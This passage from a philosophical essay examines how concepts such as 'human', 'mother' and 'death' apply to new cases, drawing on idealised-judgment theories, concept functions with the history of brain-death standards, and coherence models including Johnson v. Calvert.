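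At the same symposium, Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes his craving would go away doesn't value the drug. Lewis left open whether everyone would value the same things under those conditions. If not, things would be values only for one population or another.

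Frank Jackson and David Chalmers made the related claim that, for concepts in general, a thinker with a detailed enough description of a scenario can work out by reflection what a word applies to in it, even if she can't define the word. Their claim allows for verdicts other than yes or no. For example, someone who knew everything about the three women in Blackburn's surrogacy case might correctly conclude that none of them is simply the mother.

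In 2004 Yudkowsky described *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that uses idealised verdicts to set the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. He also imagined that people had grown up together for longer and so had more chance to influence one another.

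### Wright's question

Crispin Wright asked whether people's best judgments *determine* a concept's extension or only *track* it. Socrates asks Euthyphro a similar question about piety, whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The criterion can be true either way. Experienced assayers with good equipment would call something gold almost exactly when it was gold, but only because they can detect what it is made of. With "tasty", it is more plausible that diners' judgments determine what counts as tasty.

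Wright holds that judgments determine a concept's extension only if strict requirements are met. Reflection on the concept must be enough to show that the criterion holds for it. We must be able to describe the suitable conditions for judging without relying on facts about which things fall under the concept. There must also be no better explanation of why the judgments match the facts, such as the judges' skill at detecting them, and the concept of gold does not meet this last requirement.

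If the verdicts competent users would reach on reflection only track a concept's extension, something else fixes that extension, and the verdicts are just evidence of what it is. Well-informed users might then be the best guide to whether Neanderthals are human, but only if the question already has an answer. If the verdicts determine the extension, a new case has a correct answer when users would reach a verdict on it, and when they wouldn't, there is no fact for them to have missed.

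According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright also proposed that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends. The Encyclopedia suggests that the same could hold for what she means by a word, which would explain how she can know what she means without studying her behaviour. But Wright takes judgment as basic, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what gives a judgment its content. The criterion is more useful to someone who already accepts that familiar words have meanings and wants to know which new cases they cover.

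In 2005, David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks verdicts determine the extension should idealise them at all. We ask the person with the best watch for the time because she is most likely to be right, and that reason assumes that the time doesn't depend on her answer. A defender can reply that giving users the facts about a case ensures that they judge the actual case. Someone who mistakes a shop dummy for a person at dusk, for example, hasn't given a verdict about dummies. This reply justifies informing users, but it doesn't obviously justify requiring them to be calm, imaginative or sympathetic.

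### Who counts as suitable

"Suitable" can't mean "gets C right", because for any concept, whether prime number or happiness, something falls under it if and only if people who always get that concept right would say so, and knowing this doesn't help anyone classify anything.

The example of Smith, who always forgets to carry, shows how hard it can be to avoid this circle. She is clearly an unsuitable judge of sums, but the natural reason is that her sums are wrong. Asking her to check her work doesn't help if she forgets to carry again. Treating the majority's answer as correct would exclude her, but it would also mean that the majority could never be wrong.

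Many slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved were fully human. The criterion can exclude them for believing falsehoods about those people's minds and abilities, and perhaps for having money at stake, but not for being wrong about who is human. Suppose, though, that one slaveholder had no such false beliefs and nothing to gain, but felt no sympathy for anyone unlike himself. To exclude him, a defender of the criterion would have to require sympathy, and would need a reason for requiring it other than that sympathetic people give the right answer.

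Users must also still have the same concept after reflecting. English speakers once applied "girl" to boys as well, and people who refuse to do so today aren't correcting a mistake. But nobody can check that a concept has stayed the same by comparing its whole extension before and after, because the earlier extension is what the criterion is supposed to reveal. *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) offers a test that avoids this problem. A later pattern of use continues the earlier practice if it preserves enough of the speakers' firmly held beliefs and applications, and no rival pattern preserves significantly more. Those beliefs and applications don't have to be correct, and more than one later pattern can pass the test.

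### Mark Wilson's islanders

In 1982, the philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders who had never seen an aeroplane. They call the first one they see a bird if it comes down out of the sky, but a house if they find it on the ground in the jungle with its crew living inside. Either way, they think they are using the word in its usual sense.

Jackman retells the story with a single word, "ave". Edwin lives on an island where all birds fly and nothing else does. He believes that everything that flies is an ave and that all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands and he sees that it isn't alive, he gives up his belief that all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he decides it isn't an ave, because it isn't alive. When it takes off, he gives up his belief that everything that flies is an ave. In both histories he thinks he has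 always meant by "ave" what he means now, and his neighbours agree.

Edwin makes no careless mistake in either history, so there are two answers to what he would judge, and the criterion gives no way to choose between them. Giving him all the facts before he answers wouldn't solve this, because his beliefs favoured the two readings equally and only the order of his discoveries had decided between them. Once he has all the facts, he has to give up one of two beliefs that he holds equally firmly. He might go by whichever fact he heard first, or he might learn that he would have been just as confident of the opposite and decline to answer.

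The general problem is *order-dependence*, where equally careful users would reach different verdicts if they learned the same facts in a different order. Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, gives the example of gold, though he doesn't want to rely too much on its details. Platinum passed the older tests for gold, such as dissolving in the acid mixture aqua regia. When eighteenth-century chemists learned to tell the two metals apart, very little of what people called gold was platinum, so the chemists treated platinum as something people had mistaken for gold. The large South African platinum deposits were discovered only in the 1920s. If that platinum had entered circulation before the new tests, people might now recognise two kinds of gold, as they do with jade.

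### Where reflection starts

The order in which people consider their own values can matter as much as the order in which they learn facts. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes two ways to extrapolate values. One extends particular values to new situations, then tries to fit the results to people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about what their values should be like. The other extends the meta-preferences first and adjusts the particular values to match. He says nobody yet knows which would work better.

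Suppose a woman judges that a newborn has human rights and a chimpanzee doesn't, but she doesn't want her views about rights to depend on ancestry. If she starts from the two judgments, she may settle on membership of *Homo sapiens* as the criterion, since it fits both, and decide that her worry about ancestry was really about race and family. If she starts from the worry, she will look for a criterion other than descent, such as the ability to talk and make plans. She will then have to explain why the newborn qualifies, and she may have to reconsider the chimpanzee. She could easily exclude Neanderthals under the first approach and include them under the second, without learning anything new about them.

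### Is full information enough?

Philosophers have debated a similar proposal about wellbeing, that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In 1994, David Sobel objected that one person may be unable to combine full information about different lives. To know what Amish life is like for someone who has known nothing else, she would have to lack experience of other lives. If she tried each life in turn and forgot the others while living it, she would still have to remember them all at the end, and each memory could affect how she remembers the rest.

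Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that appreciating a life also requires the traits of someone who lives it, and that different lives require incompatible traits. A very sociable person, for example, can't appreciate solitude as fully as a hermit does. Anyone who could take on all these perspectives would be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why her wishes should decide what is good for that person.

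Classifying a Neanderthal may not require this much experience, but experience could matter for Armstrong's question of whether "happy" covers a person whom a drug keeps permanently content. Someone who had spent a year on the drug might say yes, while someone who had only read about it might say no. The first person knows more about what being on the drug is like, but the drug may also have changed how she judges happiness.

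The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for idealised values generally. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A person's idealised self may have to read it to be fully informed, and will afterwards think it improved her values, though her present self may call it brainwashing. We can't settle the dispute by requiring that idealisation leave her values unchanged, because on this view her values are whatever idealisation produces.

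Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right idealisation. The first relies on something independent of the person's attitudes, and full information is the best candidate. But information doesn't resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, and the order in which she receives it may matter. A being that knew everything might also be so alien that she would have no reason to trust it.

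The second is to go by her actual views about how to reflect. These views may conflict too, and it isn't clear why they should have authority over all her other values. It also seems she could be mistaken about how to reflect, for example by trusting a method that would lock in her present beliefs before she had learned much.

The third is to ask which procedure she would choose after idealisation, but then we have to decide how to idealise her for that choice. Requiring that she approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, because a procedure that brainwashed her could easily produce its own approval. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to, and that this choice partly creates her values.

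His argument assumes that no independent truth exists about what she should value. This makes it weaker against concepts such as gold, where we can prefer the procedure that best detects a metal's composition. It applies more directly to "human" in "human rights" if no prior fact fixes whether the phrase is about ancestry or ways of living.

### Counting only what the procedures agree on

A defender can accept that there are many reasonable idealisations and count an answer as determinate only if all of them agree on it. This is a good reply for most cases. A repainted car is still a car under any of them, and Carlsmith concedes that almost none of his plausible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks.

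The reply also works for sentences. Jackman describes a theory of *partial reference*, on which Edwin's word refers partly to birds and partly to flying things until he encounters a plane. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

| Edwin's sentence | "Ave" means bird | "Ave" means flying thing | Result |
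|---|---|---|---|
| "Some aves are tasty" | True | True | True |
| "Aves are found only on this island" | False | False | False |
| "All aves lay eggs" | True | False | Neither |

Partial reference lets us say that Edwin knew a good deal about aves even though the word's extension had a gap. But someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable. Procedures with sympathetic judges may all include Neanderthals, but that agreement may disappear if procedures without such judges also count. The cases people argue about are also the ones most likely to fall in the gap.

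### Letting users choose the procedure

Another reply is to choose the procedure by people's own standards for reflection. Armstrong mentions in the AXRP interview that designers could idealise human feedback in ways that people themselves would regard as idealising it. Yudkowsky likewise wanted the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish.

Judging each person's verdicts by her own standard avoids imposing an outsider's idea of the ideal judge, and it often works in practice. Most people already discount what they say when drunk, angry or misinformed. If Edwin thinks that a verdict shouldn't depend on which side of a plane he saw first, then by his own standard he should withdraw one that does. But that standard doesn't determine which verdict should replace it. People also disagree about whether to trust strong feelings or set them aside, so letting each person follow her own standard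 could give a shared word like "human" several extensions.

### Waiting for later use

Jackman himself thinks the actual order of events can help fix what a word meant all along. Around 1820, naturalists named a zebra found in Kenya "Grant's zebra". A few years later they called a different-looking one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra", and only afterwards discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If explorers had reached the Zambezi first, Jackman thinks, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Of the two, only the Kenyan zebras have striped feet. So whether someone spoke truly in 1820 when he said that Grant's zebra has striped feet depends partly on what naturalists did later.

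Jackman denies that this involves causing the past. A prediction that a president will win re-election can be true when someone makes it, even though the later vote makes it true. On his view, the meaning of "Grant's zebra" was *unsettled* in 1820, because events could still have gone either way. But it wasn't indeterminate, because use later settled it. If a word dies out before use settles its meaning, or its speakers split into groups with incompatible uses, its meaning remains indeterminate.

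Later speakers also can't make a word mean anything they like. Jackman treats future use as one more part of the evidence for the best overall interpretation, so some of it can turn out to be mistaken. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* also counts only changes in use that people make for epistemic rather than practical reasons. The astronomers' vote on "planet" is hard to classify, since they had learned about Eris but chose between two workable definitions.

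The view gives historians a good way to interpret earlier speakers, but it is much less help to the first people who have to apply a word to something new. They can't consult the later use, because their own decision will be part of it.

### Two first meetings with Neanderthals

Suppose people in one town first meet surviving Neanderthals as traders who bargain, joke and worry about their children. They call the Neanderthals human, and when they later hear that Neanderthals are a separate species, they conclude that not all humans are *Homo sapiens*. People in another town first hear of Neanderthals from a biologist who reports a new species of ape in a remote valley. They call the Neanderthals animals, not humans, and when they later meet some, they conclude that some animals can bargain and joke. The two towns agree about all the cases from which they learned the word "human", and both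 think they have used it in its ordinary sense.

If both towns learned all the facts, including the other town's story, some people might change their minds, and the towns might even come to agree. If every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same verdict, that would be a strong reason to accept it, but the criterion doesn't guarantee this. The towns might agree only, for example, that nobody may hunt Neanderthals or keep them in zoos, and still disagree about whether "human" applies to them. A careful person in either town would then probably stop asking what she was inclined to call Neanderthals and ask why people have a concept of human rights at all.

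## Going by what the concept was for

On this approach, a concept applies to a new case if applying it there serves the purpose for which people had the concept. For example, people use "poison" to warn one another what not to swallow. If chemists make a new substance and a spoonful of it would kill anyone, it is a poison, even if it barely resembles arsenic. Judges sometimes read old statutes the same way.

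The criterion is easy to apply to "poison" because the concept's purpose is obvious. For most concepts, the criterion needs an account of what counts as a purpose and how to find it.

### What a concept's job is

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig asked why people would have a concept of knowledge at all. Queloz (2021) reconstructs his answer in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*. Suppose a woman needs to find out whether a bear went into a cave, and she didn't see but somebody else may have. She needs an informant who is likely enough to be right, within reach, intelligible, honest with her and convincing. A word for such people would be useful, but unlike "knows", whether it applied to someone would depend on her needs at that moment. In Craig's example, Luigi knows where he buried Mario's body even though he refuses to tell anyone.

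Craig attributes the difference to people sharing their words. The woman will also want to direct others to informants who suit them, and to rely on recommendations from people whose needs differ from hers. A word that serves all these purposes has to pick out whoever is likely to be right, regardless of who is asking or whether he will answer, so it applies to Luigi. Queloz (2019), in *Genealogy and Knowledge-First Epistemology*, stresses that this story models people's needs and doesn't require that a tribe with the simpler word ever existed.

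On Queloz's more general account, a concept has a job if using it tends to have some effect that tends to satisfy a need. Even a concept that someone introduced yesterday on a whim could have a job today. Queloz also discusses what Nicholas Smyth calls *continuity failure*, in which the need that originally gave a concept its point no longer exists. Anyone who uses a concept's original job to decide how it applies to new situations therefore has to show that people still need that job done.

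Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander define a thing's function by its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because pumping by earlier hearts, not the noise, explains why animals still have hearts. Similarly, a concept's function would be whichever effects of using it explain why people kept it.

Millikan used this account to answer Kripke's sceptic. Male hoverflies intercept females by turning through an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across their eyes. There may be one angle that no male has ever needed to turn through. If so, all their past turns also fit a quus-like rule with an exception for that angle. Millikan replied that the exception plays no part in explaining why males caught females and left descendants, so it isn't part of the rule that hoverflies evolved to follow.

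On the historical account, a concept's function is a fact that people can investigate, but the mad king's new concept has no function. A concept can also have a function that nobody wants it to serve. For example, "savage" may have lasted as long as it did partly because it excused taking people's land. Kazankov, in a doctoral dissertation, puts more weight on a concept's users and takes its function to be the effects, real or merely perceived, that motivate them to keep using the expression.

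Philosophers who try to improve concepts call their work *conceptual engineering*. Jorem (2022), in *The good, the bad and the insignificant*, sums up its functional branch in two claims: the jobs a concept should do help determine what makes it good, and a revision is acceptable only if the revised concept can still do the old one's jobs. Extending "knowledge" to every belief would fail this test, because people could no longer use the word to praise someone for getting things right. Amie Thomasson, whom Jorem quotes, would first identify the concept's purpose and then work out which rules for using it would serve that purpose best. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp rely on functions of the historical kind. Bueno, in *Conceptual engineering*, objects that this leaves them without a specific mechanism for producing new concepts.

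### Death after the ventilator

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person who lost heartbeat, breathing or brain function lost the other two within minutes, so nobody had to decide which of the three mattered. Then hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which could keep oxygen reaching the heart of a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed counting such patients as dead. Doctors were to check that the patient didn't respond even to pain, had no reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests a day later. The committee argued that patients in this state were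 a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and that obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant eight months earlier. Both reasons concern what people do with the concept of death rather than what death is.

American lawyers and doctors later gave a reason of the other kind. According to Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for the states, developed the act in 1980 with the national associations of lawyers and doctors and a presidential commission, which published its recommendation in 1981. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary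 on the act's history, explains that scientists believed the brain kept the body working as an integrated whole, so the rest of the body would soon die without it. If so, the concept of death hadn't changed, because death had always been the end of the organism as a whole and a stopped heart had been a sign of it.

British doctors settled on a different standard. In 1976 the medical royal colleges published tests for the permanent loss of brainstem function, and in 1979 they concluded that a patient who met the tests' criteria was dead. The usual justification is that a person dies when they have permanently lost the capacity both to be conscious and to breathe, which depend on the brainstem. A patient with a destroyed brainstem but some activity higher in the brain could be dead by the British standard and alive by the American one.

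Robert Veatch and other philosophers wanted to go further. On their *higher-brain* proposal, a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the brainstem still works. The proposal would count patients in a permanent vegetative state as dead, although they breathe unaided and sometimes have their eyes open. No country has adopted it.

In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged the American rationale with about 175 cases of patients whose hearts kept beating for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, in one case for more than fourteen years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections. Advisory Board (2022) adds that they can go through puberty or carry a pregnancy. Shewmon argued that a body that does these things is still an integrated organism. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead by the brain standard. Her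 family moved her to New Jersey, where the law doesn't allow doctors to use that standard against a patient's religious beliefs. She went through puberty there, and her heart stopped in 2018.

The Uniform Law Commission set up a committee in 2021 to consider revising the act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the questions the committee faced. One was whether to replace "irreversible" (a function can't return) with "permanent" (it won't return, perhaps because nobody will try to restore it). Another concerned the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls hormones. It still works in some patients who meet the usual tests for brain death, so they haven't lost all functions of the entire brain.

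One proposal would have replaced the brain standard with permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes, which is close to the British standard. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that doctors could then declare people dead who still had brain activity. The committee stopped work in 2023, leaving the original wording in place. Heartland Daily News quotes an email in which the committee's leaders said they would schedule no further meetings but would keep monitoring developments. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany still called the effort paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (January 2024), while *The Enigma of Brain Death* says the committee abandoned it.

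### The jobs that "death" did

Before the ventilator, once a person was declared dead, doctors stopped treatment, undertakers buried the body, heirs claimed the estate and families mourned. Transplant surgeons later began to rely on the declaration too. These purposes are now best served by different extensions of the concept of death.

| Job | Extension that serves it best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
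| Ending treatment | Higher-brain | Treatment can no longer do anything that the patient could experience |
| Removing organs | Whole-brain or brainstem | The donor is beyond harm while the heart still supplies the organs |
| Burial | Heart and breathing | Nobody wants to bury a warm body that is still breathing |
| Inheritance | Any with a definite time | Heirs need to know who died first |
| Mourning | Varies | Some families grieve when the person can't come back, others when the heart stops |

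A concept's purpose can require an answer without favouring a particular one, as inheritance shows. In a 1958 Arkansas case, a man died at the scene of a car crash and his wife died seventeen days later without regaining consciousness. A claimant to the estate argued that the couple had died at the same moment. The court held that she had survived him because she had still been breathing. A standard based on brain function could have settled the order of deaths equally well, provided everyone knew in advance which standard the court would use.

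The obvious response is to split the concept and answer the practical questions separately, as Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody proposed in 1993. Under their proposal, doctors could end treatment once consciousness was permanently lost, surgeons could remove organs once a patient met the existing tests for brain death, and undertakers could act once the heart had stopped. American practice has partly moved this way, since families can now agree to end the treatment of a patient who is still alive. *Are you an organ donor?* (Stein 2026) reports that transplant teams may now also raise donation with a family before it has decided whether to continue life support, which the rules used to forbid.

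Splitting has drawbacks, because many people want the law to draw one line between the living and the dead. Transplant medicine depends on such a line through the *dead donor rule*. Smith (2026) explains in *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* that under this rule, surgeons may take vital organs only from dead patients, and nobody may kill a patient to obtain them. If surgeons took organs from people the law still counted as alive for other purposes, patients might stop trusting them.

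A newer procedure makes even the old heart standard hard to apply. After a donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs, and may block the arteries to the brain to keep blood from reaching it. Stein (2026), in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, reports that new guidelines are meant to protect donors during such retrievals, but that bioethicists still have troubling questions. Critics argue that circulation can't have stopped irreversibly if surgeons then restart it. Defenders reply that it has stopped permanently in the brain, which is where it matters. The defenders' view serves the purpose of providing healthy organs, but may not serve that of protecting donors.

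### How broadly to describe the job

Even a concept with one purpose may not have a definite extension, because people can describe that purpose more or less broadly. Philosophers have argued about this for decades using the example of a frog, which snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog also snaps at a lead pellet if someone flicks one past it.

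On Millikan's view, the frog has made a mistake. Its ancestors survived because their snapping caught food, so its detector is for food, and a pellet isn't food. Neander held that the detector's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so it has worked correctly and the frog is just unlucky. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the pellet is a correct target, even given a complete history of the frog's ancestors, because in their normal surroundings snapping at small, dark, moving things also caught flies.

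The same is true of "death". Shewmon's patients were alive if the word was meant to mark the point at which a body stops working as a whole, but dead if it was meant to mark the point at which no person is left to care for. Before the ventilator, people who used the word for either purpose applied it to the same bodies.

Appealing to needs doesn't remove the problem either. Queloz recommends describing needs in general terms, because general needs are more likely to have lasted, but he admits that a very general description may tell us little. He also notes that functions can depend on what interests us. To someone studying honey production, bees are for making honey, while to someone studying absinthe they are for pollinating wormwood.

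### Cappelen's objection

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argued that concepts have no purpose beyond picking out what they pick out. "Salmon" lets people talk about salmon, which they do to order dinner, protect rivers or write poems, but none of these activities is the concept's purpose. If Cappelen is right, a concept's purpose can't help us decide whether it applies to a new case, because we would have to know what the concept picks out before we could say what its purpose was.

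Functionalists can reply that this doesn't explain why people have the word "salmon" and not a word for everything that is either a salmon or a teaspoon, which would pick out its own extension just as well. There must be some reason people find it useful to group salmon together. Queloz takes a similar point from Jane Heal, who asks what makes it worthwhile to think in the particular terms we do.

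Jorem also thinks Cappelen rejects functions too hastily, since people clearly do use concepts for things. But he accepts that most concepts have many uses, some of them harmful or trivial. People use "know" to discredit one another, as in "And what do you know about that?", and nobody revising the concept needs to preserve that use. He considers several technical definitions of "function" and concludes that none of them separates the uses that matter from the rest, and that we have to judge case by case. This is a sensible answer to Cappelen, but it means purpose alone doesn't determine an extension. Someone has to decide which purposes count, and people who disagree about that will extend the concept differently.

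### Keeping the concept or replacing it

A concept that does the old job might still be a new concept under the old name, just as a siren can do the job of a church bell without being a bell. P. F. Strawson raised this objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace everyday concepts with more exact ones that served the same purpose. Strawson thought replacing them would change the subject without solving the original problem.

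Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes two ways of improving a concept. People may come to understand better what it already applied to, or they may change what it applies to. If a concept's extension were essential to it, changing what it applies to would always replace it with a new concept. Haslanger argues that, for some social concepts, a shared function can justify regarding the result as an improved version of the same concept. One of her examples is legal marriage, which has expanded to include same-sex couples.

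Going by what a concept was for is a reasonable way to decide whether it has survived a change, but it doesn't show that the new extension was already correct before anyone adopted it. Suppose a doctor in 1960 said that a patient on a ventilator, whose brain had permanently stopped working, was alive because his heart was beating. If death had always been the end of the organism as a whole, and the organism couldn't outlast its brain, then the doctor was wrong and later research exposed the mistake. Shewmon's cases cast serious doubt on that argument. The case for counting such patients as dead then depends much more on what people want the concept to do, and the later demand for organs doesn't show that the doctor's statement was false.

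Jorem thinks it doesn't much matter whether a revised concept is strictly the same one, as long as it can serve the functions that matter. That is enough for someone who wants a better concept. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that, outside fields such as science, reformers have to appeal to a concept's functions to show its users why they should accept the change. But having a good reason to adopt an extension is different from discovering that the concept already had it. The difference is smallest for words like "poison", where speakers share one obvious purpose and only one extension serves it, so the purpose is plausibly part of what they meant.

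### What "human" is for in "human rights"

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after governments had murdered millions of people whom they treated as less than human. If the purpose of "human" in "human rights" is to stop the powerful from doing this to anyone who can suffer from it and object to it, the word should cover any surviving Neanderthals. They would be at obvious risk of slavery, eviction and medical experiments. A government that could exclude them because of their skulls or DNA might also try to exclude other groups.

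The concept's purpose gives a stronger reason to count Neanderthals as human than simplicity or likeness did. But someone could describe that purpose more narrowly, as securing equal treatment within our own species, and the drafters had no reason to choose between the two descriptions because they knew of no other surviving people. A broader description, such as protecting whatever can suffer, would also cover chimpanzees and dogs, which we learned not to call human. If the purpose is to protect those who can object to how others treat them, the word might no longer cover newborn babies, whom everyone already counts as human.

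## Fitting the new case to neighbouring concepts

The Universal Declaration also connects "human" to other concepts. Article 6 gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law, and Article 15 gives everyone the right to a nationality. Calling someone human therefore affects how we apply "person" and "citizen". Most concepts have neighbours like these. If a woman is a child's mother, her parents are its grandparents, she has to support it, and it may inherit from her. So perhaps a concept extends to a new case in whichever way fits best with the concepts around it.

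### Where the idea comes from

Quine argued in 1951 that people can test a belief against experience only together with their other beliefs. An unexpected observation shows that some belief has to change, but not which one. Before surrogacy, people could believe that the woman who gives birth is the mother, that the woman who provided the egg is the mother, and that a child has only one mother. When a woman carries an embryo made from another woman's egg, these beliefs can't all be true, so people have to give up at least one of them.

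Other philosophers, including Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, developed *inferential-role* theories, on which a word's meaning consists in the inferences people are entitled to make with it. On this view, understanding "mother" means knowing what entitles someone to use the word and what follows from using it. But if every inference contributed to the meaning, two people who disagreed about anything to do with mothers would mean different things by the word. If only some inferences contribute, someone has to decide which ones, and surrogacy raises that same question.

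The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that people classify things using their theories about the world. When a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on, others conclude that he is drunk. They needn't have seen a drunk person do this before, because drunkenness would explain it. Theories could also determine how much each feature counts in judgments of likeness. Here, though, someone with a theory about heredity would give most weight to the egg, while someone with a theory about how pregnancy creates a bond would give most weight to carrying the child.

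### Coherence as a sum of weights

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) define "fits best" precisely in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*. Two claims that support each other have a *positive constraint* between them, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a *negative constraint*, which a person satisfies only by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight. The most coherent way to divide a set of claims into accepted and rejected is the one that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

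Here is an illustration with invented weights. Ellen supplies an egg and Grace carries the child, and everyone accepts these two facts. Four other claims are open: that Ellen is the mother, that Grace is the mother, that the child is Ellen's heir, and that the child is Grace's heir. The constraints are:

- "Ellen supplied the egg" supports "Ellen is the mother" (weight 3).
- "Grace gave birth" supports "Grace is the mother" (weight 3).
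- "Ellen is the mother" conflicts with "Grace is the mother", because a child has only one mother (weight 4).
- Each woman's being the mother supports the child's being her heir (weight 2 for each woman).

If Ellen alone is the mother and the child is her heir, W is 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 11. The last 2 comes from rejecting both claims about Grace. The table gives the totals when the child is the heir of whoever counts as its mother.

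| Who is the mother? | Starting weights | Weight of the egg raised from 3 to 4 | Weight of "only one mother" lowered from 4 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Grace | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two opposite answers tie with the starting weights. Changing one weight slightly makes Ellen the mother, and changing another gives the child two mothers.

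Inheritance adds 4 to every total, so it doesn't help anyone choose. A neighbouring concept is no evidence about how to apply "mother" if how we apply it depends entirely on how we apply "mother". Inheritance would help if something else had already settled who the child inherits from. If a court had ruled that the child was Ellen's heir, the starting total for Grace alone would fall to 9, while the total for Ellen alone would stay at 11.

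Finding the best division gets much harder as the number of claims grows. A hundred claims can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method. One approximate method guarantees a W of at least 87.8% of the maximum. That may not be enough to get the right answer, since Grace scores 11 out of a possible 12 (92%) even when the weights favour Ellen. Considering the claims one at a time is quicker, but the result can depend on their order, as it did for Edwin and the aeroplane.

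### Johnson v. Calvert

In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), the Supreme Court of California decided a case much like Ellen and Grace's. Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark signed a contract with Anna Johnson, who agreed, for $10,000, to carry an embryo made from their egg and sperm and to give up the child. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and in July Johnson demanded the rest of the money and said she would otherwise keep the child. Each side then asked the courts to rule on who the parents were, and Johnson gave birth to a boy in September.

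The court applied California's Uniform Parentage Act of 1975, which the legislature had passed to give children of unmarried parents equal status. Surrogacy disputes were then virtually unknown. The court held that a woman could prove she was a child's natural mother by having given birth or by a blood test showing a genetic tie. Johnson had given birth to the child and Calvert had the genetic tie, but the court said that "for any child California law recognizes only one natural mother".

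The court found no clear preference in the Act for either proof. It also quoted a law professor's discussion of an old maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. The maxim might mean that giving birth makes a woman the mother, or only that it is conclusive evidence of a genetic tie.

The court broke the tie by considering what the parties had intended. It ruled that when the two proofs identify different women, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child and raise it as her own, which in this case was Calvert. By the same rule, a woman who gives birth from a donated egg and intends to raise the child is its mother, so the same division of biological roles can lead to opposite answers. The American Civil Liberties Union had suggested recognising two mothers, but the court refused, partly because this would diminish Calvert's role. The Los Angeles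 Times (1993) reported that the vote was 6–1 and that no American court had decided such a question before.

Justice Joyce Kennard, who dissented, agreed that both women qualified and that the Act allowed only one mother. But she thought the majority had taken its tie-breaker from the wrong parts of the law. In her view, it got the question of who caused the child to exist from tort law, the question of who first had the idea of the child from intellectual property law, and the enforcement of the parties' bargain from contract law. Because children are not property, she would have looked to family law and asked what was best for the child. The majority replied that this confused parentage with custody, because a court has to know who the parents are before it decides who should look after the child.

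Ronald Dworkin's account of law makes fit with existing law part of the test of a good decision, but both opinions arguably fit some of it. They differed on which concepts neighbouring "mother" should count, which the Act did not specify.

### Reflective equilibrium

People can also look for coherence between their verdicts on particular cases and their general principles. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Goodman with first proposing this method to justify rules of inference. On his view, people should amend a rule that leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference that breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls later named the method *reflective equilibrium* and brought it into ethics. It is one account of the reflection needed to reach an idealised verdict.

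Suppose a woman believes that Grace is the mother but also that motherhood is a genetic relation. She has to revise one of these beliefs, and she keeps adjusting her verdicts and principles until they agree. She could also start from a more general conviction, such as that nobody should be able to buy a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality".

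Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A person has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores them on three measures:

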